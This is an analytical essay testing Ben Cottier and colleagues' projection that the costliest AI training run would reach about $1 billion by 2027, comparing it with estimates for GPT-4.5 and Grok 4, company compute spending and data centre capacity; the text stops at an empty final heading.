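# Ben Cottier's projections of AI training costs, checked against later spending

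## What was projected, and how the figure was made

Ben Cottier is a senior researcher at Epoch AI, a research organisation that gathers data on the computing power and money that go into AI systems. According to his Epoch AI profile, he works on cost trends and the spread of AI capabilities, and now leads the organisation's data centre project. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024), Cottier, Rahman and colleagues at Epoch and Stanford University estimated that the cost of training the largest models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. They projected that if the trend continued, the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027.

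Training a model means repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside it until it predicts its training data well. For a large model, this takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Researchers measure the work in FLOP (arithmetic operations) and the chip time in chip-hours (one chip running for one hour). Developers also run many small trials and abandon some large attempts, but the $1 billion refers only to the final training run, which Epoch AI defines as the one that directly produced the released version.

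### Four prices for one model

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost anywhere from $40 million to $800 million, depending on what one counts.

- The amortised cost is the share of the hardware's value that the final training run used up, plus the energy. Cottier and colleagues put it at $40 million.
- The cloud-price cost is the run's chip-hours multiplied by the price of renting those chips. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2024), a chapter of the university's yearly AI Index, has $78 million, an estimate made with Epoch.
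- The acquisition cost is the full purchase price of the chips, servers and networking, about $800 million. The hardware is still there when the run ends, so most of this money buys later work.
- The full development cost adds experiments, failed attempts and researchers' pay. Cottier and colleagues assume that all this takes 1.2 to 4 times the computing of the final run. For GPT-4 the hardware part comes to $90 million, and across the four models they examined this way, staff made up 29% to 49% of the total.

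The projection uses the first of these four measures, amortised cost, in 2023 dollars. A report that a company spent a billion dollars on a model can confirm the projection only if we know which measure the report uses.

### The models behind the trend

The growth rate comes from Epoch's database of notable models, which then held 796 entries. A model qualified if it advanced the state of the art on a recognised benchmark, reached 1,000 citations or a million monthly users, or had similar historical importance. Cottier and colleagues selected the 276 models that had a training compute estimate and were published between 1 October 2015 and 31 December 2023. They then kept the 41 that each ranked among the ten models with the most training compute at the time of release. These are the "frontier models" in the paper's title.

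The ranking uses compute alone, so a run on cheap, efficient chips can count as frontier while a more expensive run on worse chips does not. The cutoff of ten seems to matter little, since cutoffs of three, five or twenty give similar growth. Selecting models by their distance from the compute trend instead gave slower growth, but it also excluded many of the early models.

The database has changed since the trend was first fitted, which matters for anyone refitting it today. In late November 2026 it held 3,731 models, of which Epoch AI had marked 1,128 as notable and estimated training costs for only 225. Epoch AI's citation threshold for notable models is now 5,000, and a training cost above $1 million or 1% of the record cost, whichever is higher, is now enough to qualify a model by itself. Epoch AI's database page defines "frontier" models as the top ten by compute, while its documentation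 of the data fields defines them as the top five.

The paper also exists in two versions. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) posted the first in May 2024, using 45 models and giving a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1 around the same estimate of 2.4. In the February 2025 revision, they dropped fine-tuned versions of models already on the list, to avoid counting costs twice, and switched to a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Their estimate of cost growth based on cloud prices fell from 2.6 to 2.5 times a year, and the projected date for a single run to draw one gigawatt of power moved from 2029 to 2028.

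The billion-dollar claim also changed slightly. The May 2024 version put the cost of the largest run "in 2027" at over $1 billion. The revision projects a cost of "about $1 billion" for the most expensive publicly announced model "by the start of 2027", though its abstract keeps the looser "more than a billion dollars by 2027". The start-of-2027 wording is the one to check because it comes with a date, a set of models and a starting figure.

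### From chip price to training cost

The amortised method charges a training run for the value its chips lose during the run. Chips lose value because newer chips do more for the same money. Cottier and colleagues set the loss at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, the rate at which the computing power per dollar of graphics chips (GPUs) had been improving. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so after one year a chip keeps 10^−0.14, or about 72%, of its value. They ignore breakdowns, mainly because Nvidia repairs or replaces faulty chips under warranty.

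In one line, before energy:

amortised cost ≈ starting value per chip × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

The 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. The 0.32 is 0.14 × ln 10, a linear approximation of the fraction of its value a chip loses in a year. For a run lasting a full year, it gives a loss of 32% of the chip's value, while the exact figure is 28%. For a run of three or four months, the difference hardly matters. The approximation lets the method use total chip-hours, which are easier to find than the number of chips and the length of the run separately.

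BLOOM is a good worked example because the research project behind this open language model published its chip-hours, which totaled 1,161,261 on Nvidia's A100. A few of the inputs below are round numbers.

1. An A100 sold for about $15,000 in 2020. The rest of the server multiplies that by 1.66 and the network between servers by another 1.23, which makes about $30,600 per chip.
2. Suppose training began a year and a half after the chips became available. The starting value is then $30,600 × 10^(−0.14 × 1.5), or about $18,900.
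3. Dividing 1,161,261 chip-hours by 8,760 gives 132.6 chip-years. Multiplying by $18,900 and by 0.32 gives about $0.81 million.
4. For energy, take 0.8 kilowatts of rated server power per chip, of which training draws 75% on average, and add 25% for cooling and power distribution. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour this comes to about $0.07 million.

The total is $0.88 million, which falls between the two figures Cottier and colleagues give a few lines apart, $0.8 million and $900,000. The same steps applied to Llama 2-70B, a Meta model trained for 1,720,320 A100-hours, give about $0.94 million, compared with $1.10 million in Epoch AI's database.

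The formula also explains how GPT-4 can cost $40 million to train on hardware bought for $800 million. SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the chip industry, reported that about 20,000 A100s ran for 90 to 100 days, and *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) uses the same duration. OpenAI finished training in August 2022, so the chips had already fallen to roughly 57% of their purchase price when the run began. About a quarter of a year of depreciation at 0.32 a year uses up 8% of that remaining value, or a little under 5% of the purchase price. For 20,000 chips, the method gives an amortised cost of $32 million and a purchase cost of about $610 million. Both are about a fifth below the published figures, which suggests that Cottier and colleagues assumed closer to 26,000 chips.

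Google's models are harder to price because Google trains them on its own chips, TPUs, and has never sold the ones in question. Cottier and colleagues made a low estimate from manufacturing costs and a high one from the price of comparable GPUs, then took the geometric mean, about $5,000 a chip. This estimate is one reason that Gemini Ultra, Google's largest model of 2023, comes out at only $30 million although it used more compute than GPT-4. Another is that the formula had already written off more than half the value of its chips by the time training began. Without the models that depend on these TPU estimates, costs grew by a factor of 3.0 a year (90% interval 2.4 to 3.7), and the trend line fits the remaining 22 models better. Since the projection starts from GPT-4, which was trained on GPUs, 3.0 was arguably the more natural rate to extend.

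### Cloud prices and known costs

The cloud-price method instead multiplies chip-hours by a rental price. Cottier and colleagues matched each model to its most likely cloud provider (Microsoft for OpenAI, Google for Google) and took the price nearest in date. They used the rate for a three-year commitment because quotes they requested from providers showed that actual prices can be well below list prices.

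Estimates based on cloud rental prices average about twice the amortised ones. In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, their summary for Epoch's website, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) treat the higher figures as overestimates because many developers own the hardware they train on. For Gemini Ultra, Stanford HAI's estimate is $191 million, more than six times the amortised figure. The two methods therefore give different answers for the most expensive model of 2023.

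The growth rate, however, is nearly the same, at 2.5 times a year (90% interval 2.1 to 3.1, from 36 models). Cottier and colleagues take this as a sign that the trend is robust. The agreement is some evidence of that, but it tests the price per chip-hour rather than the number of chip-hours. Both methods start from the same chip-hours, so an error there would affect both results.

Cottier and his co-authors tested their estimates against actual spending on two models whose developers had disclosed both the computing used and the cost. BLOOM's project cost about $3 million including experiments, and the final training run used 37% of the project's energy, which implies about $1.2 million for that run. The amortised estimate is lower, at $0.8 to $0.9 million, and the cloud-price estimate is higher, at $2.0 million. The training logbook for OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3, lists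 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. The cloud-price estimate of $1.5 million is 25% below that, and the amortised estimate of $0.7 million is 65% below.

Two models are limited evidence, and each training run cost less than a twentieth as much as GPT-4's, but the amortised method gave a low estimate for both. Part of the gap for OPT may come from the approximate hourly rate in the logbook.

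Cottier and colleagues simulated the uncertainty in each input and found a 90% range of 0.3 to 4 times the estimate for any single model trained on GPUs, and 0.2 to 5 times for one trained on TPUs. The chip-hours alone are uncertain by a factor of three. Changing the depreciation rate from 0.14 to 0.10 or 0.18 shifts costs by only 10% to 15% and barely changes the growth rate. A faster rate makes the chips worth less at the start of the run but uses up more of that value during it, and the two effects partly cancel.

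### Extending the line to 2027

GPT-4 appeared in March 2023, 3.8 years before the start of 2027. Multiplying its $40 million cost by 2.4 for each of those years ($40 million × 2.4^3.8) gives about $1.1 billion. Later models can be compared with this trend line. It starts at the record holder, GPT-4, but uses the growth rate of the 41 frontier models, so it assumes that the record cost grows as fast as costs across the group.

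Cottier and colleagues print no error range for the 2027 figure, but their own intervals supply one.

| Starting cost in March 2023 | Growth per year | Cost at the start of 2027 | Line crosses $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 million | 2.4 | $1.1 billion | November 2026 |
| $40 million | 2.0 (low end of interval) | $0.56 billion | November 2027 |
| $40 million | 2.9 (high end of interval) | $2.3 billion | March 2026 |
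| $40 million | 3.0 (without TPU models) | $2.6 billion | February 2026 |
| $80 million (doubled) | 2.4 | $2.2 billion | about the end of January 2026 |
| $78 million (cloud price) | 2.5 | $2.5 billion | December 2025 |
| $12 million (0.3 times) | 2.4 | $0.33 billion | spring 2028 |
| $160 million (4 times) | 2.4 | $4.5 billion | April 2025 |

Uncertainty about the growth rate alone gives a range of $0.56 billion to $2.3 billion. The starting figure, GPT-4's estimated cost, matters more. The crossing would come well over a year later if GPT-4 cost a third of the estimate, and well over a year earlier if it cost four times the estimate. Doubling GPT-4's cost to approximate cloud prices brings the crossing forward by nine or ten months, or by about eleven if the cloud method's growth rate is used too. Some of this error would cancel if later models were priced with the same formula. For example,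 a wrong depreciation rate would bias both estimates in the same direction, but an error in GPT-4's chip-hours would affect only the GPT-4 estimate and so would not cancel.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a much higher forecast in April 2024, saying that developers would probably spend close to a billion dollars on a single training run that year. Cottier and colleagues read this as an amortised cost and noted that it was ahead of their trend. Their trend line is at only about $190 million at the end of 2024.

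### The January 2023 report

Cottier had studied the growth of training costs once before, alone, in Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023). He estimated the cost of training 124 systems from 2009 to 2022 and found that it grew by 0.49 orders of magnitude a year, or about 3.1 times. For 25 especially large systems since late 2015, it grew by only 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, or about 1.6 times. He concluded that the cost of the most expensive runs was growing significantly more slowly than the cost of notable systems in general.

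Cottier made a rough estimate of each system's cost by dividing its training compute by the amount of computing that a dollar spent on GPUs would buy at the time. He assumed that every chip served for two years and ran at 35% of its peak speed, and he left out the cost of energy and of the network between servers. The most expensive system by this estimate was Minerva, a Google model from June 2022, at $3.27 million.

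He made several widely differing projections from this. Simple extrapolation from Minerva put the most expensive run at $60 million by the start of 2025. Cottier thought his estimates were probably too low, and his best guess for that date was $200 million. After giving weight to other forecasters, he raised it to $380 million, with a 90% interval from $55 million to $1.5 billion. He expected growth of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year from there, which would take a single run past $233 billion, 1% of American GDP in 2021, in about 2040. The fitted trend for large systems, without these adjustments, gave $80 million for 2030. The 2024 trend line passes $80 million around the start of 2024.

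Between the January 2023 report and the 2024 paper, estimated growth in training costs for the largest models rose from 0.2 to 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, partly because of new data and partly because of new accounting. GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra entered the sample. Cottier and colleagues now priced the actual chips, servers and networks, including Google's TPUs, and replaced the "large-scale" category with the top-ten rule. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go-playing system, shows how much these changes could affect the growth estimate. In the January 2023 report, its estimated cost was $1.5 million, so the record had only about doubled by the time of Minerva, nearly five years later. In the first version of the 2024 paper, its estimated cost was $600,000, and GPT-4's $40 million was 67 times that.

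Cottier partly anticipated this in January 2023, when he wrote that growth for the largest systems would most likely exceed 0.3 orders of magnitude a year for some period once AI had a visible effect on the economy. His adjusted guess has also held up better than his fitted trends. At 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, his $380 million for the start of 2025 grows to about $950 million by the start of 2027, close to the 2024 projection. This is partly luck, because he started from twice the trend line's value for the start of 2025 and then assumed about half its growth.

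## Comparing the projection with the cost of single training runs

Developers of the largest models rarely publish the cost of a final training run, so anyone checking the projection has to estimate that cost. The estimate takes four steps.

1. Find the chip-hours. Where there is evidence about the size of the cluster and the length of the run, multiply the two. Where there is only an estimate of training compute, divide it by the FLOP that one chip performs in an hour.
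2. Choose a price per chip-hour, either a rental price or an amortised one.
3. Convert to 2023 dollars. American consumer prices rose about 3% from 2023 to 2024 and nearly 3% more in 2025, so this step changes little.
4. Compare the result with the projected cost on the model's release date, using the same kind of cost. The trend line is for amortised costs. A matching line for cloud prices starts from GPT-4's $78 million and grows 2.5 times a year, and by 2025 it is more than twice as high.

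GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 are the most useful cases because both were among the most expensive training runs of their time and Epoch AI has explained how it estimated the cost of each.

### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 without disclosing its training compute or cost. Epoch AI estimated the size of the training cluster partly from satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona, and thinks the run probably began in May 2024 and ended in September. Epoch AI's low and high figures are 10th and 90th percentiles, and the middle column is their geometric mean.

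| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 chips | 40,000 | 63,000 | 100,000 |
| Days of training | 90 | 122 | 165 |
| Rental price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $2.12 | $3.00 |

The middle values give about 185 million chip-hours and a cost of about $390 million. The cost is $130 million with all three inputs at their low values and $1.2 billion with all three at their high values, but they are unlikely to all be at the same extreme. If the three vary independently, the 80% range is roughly $205 million to $750 million.

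The central estimate for GPT-4.5 is about $380 million in 2023 dollars, which is about 20% below the cloud-price trend line's value of $470 million for February 2025. The cloud-price line is the fairer comparison because OpenAI owned very little hardware in 2024 and rented its chips. The estimate is 70% above the amortised-cost line's value of $220 million, but that comparison sets a rental cost against amortised costs.

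GPT-4.5's cost can also be estimated from its training FLOP, which Epoch AI inferred from the model's benchmark scores. Its list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 35% of that speed, the run would take 51 million chip-hours and cost about $110 million, which is less than a third of the cluster-based estimate and well below either line. When Epoch AI tested the benchmark method on models with known compute, it found an average error of a factor of 2.2. It had better evidence about GPT-4.5's cluster than about its FLOP, so the higher cost is more credible.

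### Grok 4

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training took 246 million H100-hours, based on what xAI had disclosed about the previous model, Grok 3, and on assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up. It warns that xAI's public statements are often vague.

Epoch AI priced these hours in two ways. Renting the chips at $1.90 to $2.20 an hour gives $490 million. The other estimate adds the run's share of the chips' depreciation to the cost of 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity at 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. That also comes to $490 million, or about $465 million in 2023 dollars. The trend line is at $305 million for July 2025, so on this amortised estimate Grok 4 cost about 50% more than projected. It cost about 30% less than the $655 million on the cloud-price line.

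The amortised estimate is calculated slightly differently from the trend line, because the formula used by Cottier and colleagues first writes down the chips for the time since they came on the market. Suppose an H100 sold for $30,000, or about $60,500 with its share of the server and network, and training began two years after the chips became available. Each chip is then worth about $31,800 when training starts. The run's 28,100 chip-years use up about $285 million of value, and electricity brings the total to around $320 million, almost exactly on the line. Chip prices from $25,000 to $40,000 give totals of $280 million to $420 million. The formula probably understates what the run cost xAI, which bought its chips in 2024, when H100s had lost much less of their price than the formula assumes.

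| Model | Type of cost | Estimate (2023 dollars) | Projected for release date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Cloud price | $380 million | $470 million |
| GPT-4.5 | Amortised, taken as half the cloud price | $190 million | $220 million |
| Grok 4 | Cloud price | $465 million | $655 million |
| Grok 4 | Amortised, Epoch AI's method | $465 million | $305 million |
| Grok 4 | Amortised, 2024 paper's formula | $320 million | $305 million |

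Every estimate in the table is within a factor of 1.6 of its projection. These differences are well within the paper's error range for a single model, so they are too small to be evidence against the trend. The trend fit the estimates well up to mid-2025.

### What developers have said about their own costs

In April 2024, Dario Amodei forecast that a training run would cost close to a billion dollars that year, which looks too high. In an interview late in 2024, according to the Marketing AI Institute, he guessed that training runs then cost around a billion dollars and would cost a few billion the following year. He did not say which models he meant or what the figures included. GPT-4.5 cost about $390 million, less than half of a billion dollars. Grok 3, released the same month, would have cost about $450 million if xAI paid as much per FLOP as it did for Grok 4. Amodei may have been counting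 more than the final training run. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the total computing used to develop a model is, at the median, 2.2 times the computing in its final run, which would raise GPT-4.5's cost to about $860 million.

Anthropic's models from this period were much cheaper. In a comment quoted by Epoch AI, Amodei put the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at "a few $10M's" and added that training had not involved any larger or more expensive model. Anthropic gave a similar figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, "a few tens of millions of dollars", in a message to the writer Ethan Mollick that Willison (2025) reposted, and added that future models would be much bigger. The trend line is at about $120 million for the first model's release date and $220 million for the second's. The lower figures aren't evidence against the projection, because it concerns only the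 most expensive model at any time and Sonnet was Anthropic's mid-sized line. Neither statement includes chip-hours or a price per hour, and it is unclear whether either total includes experiments.

Using these figures also risks circularity. Epoch AI estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's training compute from the cost Anthropic gave, and did the same for Mistral Large using a cloud provider's price list. Converting those FLOP estimates back into dollars just recovers the developer's own number.

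The Chinese company DeepSeek has published the most detailed figures. Its technical report on V3, from December 2024, lists 2.788 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, this comes to $5.576 million. Because the price is assumed, the total isn't a record of what DeepSeek spent. It also leaves out earlier research and all experiments on the model's design and data. DeepSeek later gave a cost of $294,000 for R1, a reasoning model built on V3, which covers the extra training but not V3 itself.

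DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million is the cost of its final training run at cloud prices. The comparable figure for GPT-4.5 is $390 million, about 70 times as much. Comparing V3's figure with a company's yearly spending or the price of a data centre would exaggerate the gap. V3 was also far from the most expensive model of its time, so its low cost does not contradict a projection of the most expensive model's cost.

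### The missing runs of 2026

As of early December 2026, no developer appears to have disclosed a single training run costing more than $1 billion, and no detailed outside estimate seems to exceed that figure. There also seem to be no documented costs for OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-6 series, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Fable, xAI's Grok 5, Google's Gemini 3 and 4, or Meta's Muse Wonder.

In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts the highest training cost in Epoch AI's model database, in 2023 dollars. By July 2026 the record had grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4, to about $400 million. In an overview of its work with data from the same month, Epoch AI still names Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the record had reached ten times GPT-4's cost by July 2025, it would have grown 2.7 times a year, faster than projected. If it then did not change for a year,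 the average falls to 2.0 times a year. The trend line had risen to about $720 million by July 2026, and it passed $1 billion in November 2026.

*Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a guess of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for a model that is "probably Mythos 5". At Grok 4's cost per FLOP, training it would cost almost $1.3 billion. Newer chips do more computing per dollar, though. Epoch AI's estimates put the capital cost for each H100's worth of computing about 30% lower at xAI's *Colossus 2* data centre than at the older *Colossus 1*, which would bring the run down to about $0.9 billion. So if the guess is right, the projection is about right too, but Anthropic has not confirmed the guess.

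A larger run may not exist. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes companies using much of their computing for experiments, to find the best training recipe before committing to a long and expensive run. Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model, but assessments did not find it much better than smaller models such as GPT-5. A company that saw this result could sensibly have delayed its own largest run.

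The other possibility is that billion-dollar runs have happened but nobody outside the companies can estimate their cost. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI developers' transparency out of 100, reports that the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that training compute was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, which added new indicators and rated Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. But secrecy about compute is not new. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* describes the whole industry as systemically opaque about it, and lists it among the areas where many companies have stayed opaque for three years.

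Epoch AI used to fill some of these gaps by estimating training compute from benchmark scores. It does not use that method for reasoning models, which do extra computing while they answer, because their scores may have a different relationship to training compute. Its list therefore has no FLOP figure for OpenAI's o1 and o3 or for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most leading models are now reasoning models, so the method no longer covers the models that matter most to the projection.

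One well-documented billion-dollar run would confirm the projection, but the absence of one is only weak evidence against it. The database record can rise only when somebody has enough evidence to estimate a new model's cost, so it is best read as a lower bound. The record also depends too much on which developers talk about their clusters. Grok 4 may hold it partly because Musk discusses xAI's hardware in public and Google's executives mostly don't discuss theirs.

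### What a gigawatt run would cost

Data centres are harder to hide than training runs, so their size at least shows whether a billion-dollar run is physically possible. Epoch AI modelled a typical American data centre with one gigawatt of power for its computing equipment. Owning and running it costs about $8.5 billion a year, including the building, staff, electricity and financing. A training run that used the whole site for 90 days would cost about $2.1 billion, passing $1 billion after six weeks. The cost depends heavily on how long the equipment lasts. The same 90-day run would cost $3.2 billion if the equipment lasted three years and $1.7 billion if it lasted seven.

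The trend line leaves out buildings and staff. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the computing hardware alone at $30 billion per gigawatt. Under the 2024 paper's formula, a gigawatt of new hardware loses about 8% of its value, or $2.4 billion, in 90 days, and electricity adds roughly $0.15 billion. The total is a little higher than the full ownership cost because the formula writes off new chips so quickly.

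Ninety days is a moderate assumption. Epoch AI found that training times for the largest language models have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It also calculated that runs longer than about nine months make little sense, because a developer would do better to start later with improved chips and algorithms.

Cottier and colleagues based their projection of a one-gigawatt training run in 2028 on a separate power trend, which starts at about 35 megawatts for Gemini Ultra's cluster and grows by a factor of 2.2 each year. On that trend, the largest run of July 2025 would have needed about 120 megawatts, but Grok 4 probably needed more. xAI trained it at Colossus 1, which had the equivalent of about 200,000 H100s from February 2025. With Epoch AI's allowances for other equipment and cooling, that many chips need up to 340 megawatts. They could have done all of Grok 4's chip-hours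 in 51 days, and even half of them would have needed up to 170 megawatts.

Sites big enough for a gigawatt run already exist. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) has three close to that size in November:

- New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic, at 1,037 megawatts
- Colossus 2, at 946 megawatts
- OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824 megawatts

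These figures cover only the computing equipment, whereas the paper's gigawatt includes cooling and power distribution. Epoch AI's cost model adds 14% for those, which would bring Colossus 2 to almost 1,080 megawatts and Abilene to about 940. Two sites therefore exceed the paper's threshold more than a year before the projected date. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the record power capacity of a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. This equals growth of 2.3 times a year, close to the rate Cottier and colleagues found for training runs.

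However, a training run at a gigawatt site does not necessarily use the whole site. SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called, shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor, and Musk wrote in April 2026 that seven models were in training there. New Carlisle and Abilene each have only one listed user, Anthropic and OpenAI respectively, which makes a site-wide run easier to arrange. But both companies also need chips for experiments and for serving customers, and neither has announced a run that used a whole site.

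## Reading company accounts for the cost of training

Outsiders know far more about AI companies' total spending on computing than about the cost of any one training run. That total also covers serving models to users, running experiments, generating synthetic training data and training models that the companies never release. Final training runs are a small part of it, and estimating the cost of one from the total takes several assumptions.

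### Total compute spending

The primary source for Anthropic is its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus for its planned share sale, filed on 26 October. It reports a single total for "compute and infrastructure expense". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives that total as $8.945 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier. Anthropic added the third quarter when it amended the filing on 2 November, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra, gives $9.863 billion for that quarter and $18.808 billion for the first nine months. The interim accounts are unaudited.

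For 2023 the figure was only $433 million, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic spent $4.381 billion in the first nine months of 2025. Its fourth-quarter revenue was about $2.04 billion, and Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, puts the ratio of revenue to compute spending at 0.69. That implies compute spending of about $3.0 billion for the quarter, which brings the total for the year to roughly $7.3 billion.

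The compute total combines development and serving. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Sebastian Herrera and Kahn, 2026) reports them separately for the first half of 2026, with $2.4 billion for serving customers and $9.7 billion in "computing and infrastructure costs" for research and development. These add up to $12.1 billion, more than the whole compute total, so the $9.7 billion can't all be compute. It is probably Anthropic's entire research and development expense, including salaries.

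The $2.4 billion is more useful. If it covers all serving, the other $6.5 billion of compute, or 73%, went to development. That share is probably too high, because companies can book the cost of serving free users under other headings, such as marketing. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on development compute and $2.7 billion on serving in 2025, or about 60% and 40%. The reports relied on projections from December 2025, but the estimated total of $6.8 billion is within 10% of the $7.3 billion derived above.

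OpenAI has not published a prospectus, and its figures come from leaks and press reports. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent $3 billion on training, $1.8 billion on serving and about $2 billion on research. The research figure assumes that a $1 billion expense, which OpenAI reported spreading over "multiple years", was spread over two. Since it is unclear how OpenAI distinguishes training from research, Epoch AI combines them into $5 billion of development compute.

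Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's commitment for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple its 2025 budget, which implies about $17 billion for 2025. OpenAI's leaked accounts for 2025 fit that figure reasonably well. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports total costs of $34 billion, with close to half going to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest compute supplier. Some of the money paid to Microsoft may have been for things other than compute, and OpenAI also rents chips from other suppliers.

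| | Compute spending | Part spent on development |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | $0.43 billion | no figure |
| Anthropic, 2025 | about $7.3 billion | about $4.1 billion |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.9 billion | at most about $6.5 billion |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $9.9 billion | no figure |
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $6.8 billion | about $5 billion |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $17 billion | about half |
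| OpenAI, 2026 | about $50 billion (committed) | no figure |

Coverage of Anthropic's filing also includes much larger numbers. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) took its headline figure from the October version, and a week later *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported commitments of $895.4 billion. These figures are commitments to future payments, some due as late as 2045. Only $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, and that too will pay for serving models as well as developing them.

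### Comparing growth rates

Epoch AI estimates that compute spending is growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x a year at OpenAI. Both rates are well above the 2.4x a year that Cottier and colleagues found for training costs, but compute spending and training costs are different measures.

The most important difference is that company totals include serving, which grows with the number of customers. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, and serving the additional users required more chips. A company can also release more models each year, or run more experiments, without making its largest run more expensive. Its compute spending could therefore grow by a factor of 4 a year while the cost of its largest run grows by a factor of 2.4. After three years, spending would be 64 times higher and the run would cost about 14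 times as much, so the run's share of spending would have fallen by almost four fifths.

Anthropic also started from a low base. In all of 2023, it spent about half as much on compute as the hardware for GPT-4 cost to buy. Part of its spending growth since then comes from catching up with other developers, whereas the growth rate of 2.4x per year is for the most compute-intensive models from any developer.

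Prices also affect the comparison. The paper's costs are amortised and in 2023 dollars, while Anthropic's accounts record what it paid, mostly to rent chips. In the third quarter, $5.0 billion of the bill went on short-term compute, which Anthropic describes as significantly more expensive than compute under its multi-year contracts. If the premium was 50%, the same computing under long contracts would have cost $1.7 billion less. OpenAI's computing grew faster than its spending. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity, measured in H100-equivalents, roughly quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025.

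### The share that goes to final training runs

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, provides the best evidence on how companies divide their development compute. It combines Epoch AI's existing estimate for OpenAI with estimates for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Both companies disclosed their development compute spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. They had also published most of their models, so Denain and Wu could estimate what the final runs cost.

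A company pays for training some months before it releases the model, so Denain and Wu compared the spending in each period with the models released in a period starting and ending one quarter later.

| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending period | 2024 | October 2024 to September 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
| Models released | April 2024 to March 2025 | 2025 | October 2024 to September 2025 |
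| Company's development compute | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Share spent on final runs | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Implied cost of all final runs | $480 million | $32 million | $27 million |
| Development compute ÷ final runs | 10 | 4.4 | 8 |

For the Chinese models, Denain and Wu mostly converted training compute in FLOP to dollars. They assumed H800 chips running at 15% to 35% of peak speed in ordinary training, and a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. They drew values from these ranges 50,000 times to see how much the result varied. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, uses chips less efficiently. The study's main text gives a range of 5% to 20% of peak speed for it, but the appendix gives 1% to 10%, which would make that part of training more expensive.

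Denain and Wu say the error bars on all three shares are wide. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run they estimate cost $18 million, with a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. They consider this an underestimate because MiniMax's total still includes whatever it spent on developing Hailuo.

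Another problem is that the MiniMax share may be too high. Epoch AI's separate breakdown of company spending puts MiniMax's development compute at $142 million for the first three quarters of 2025, while Denain and Wu put it at $141 million for those quarters plus the last quarter of 2024. The two figures may use different definitions, but if the $142 million figure is right, including the last quarter of 2024 would add perhaps $20 million to $45 million and lower the share to between 17% and 20%.

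For OpenAI, most of the uncertainty comes from GPT-4.5, which accounts for about $390 million of the $480 million. The rough 80% range for that run is 4% to 15% of OpenAI's development compute. Total development compute is also uncertain. If OpenAI was spreading its research spending over three years instead of two, the total was $6 billion, and the $480 million drops to 8% of it.

Z.ai's true share may be below 12.3%, because the $216 million covers only fees to outside compute providers, not equipment that Z.ai owns. The exact shares are uncertain, but they would have to be very wrong for final runs to make up most of development spending at any of the three companies.

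### Was the paper's multiplier too low?

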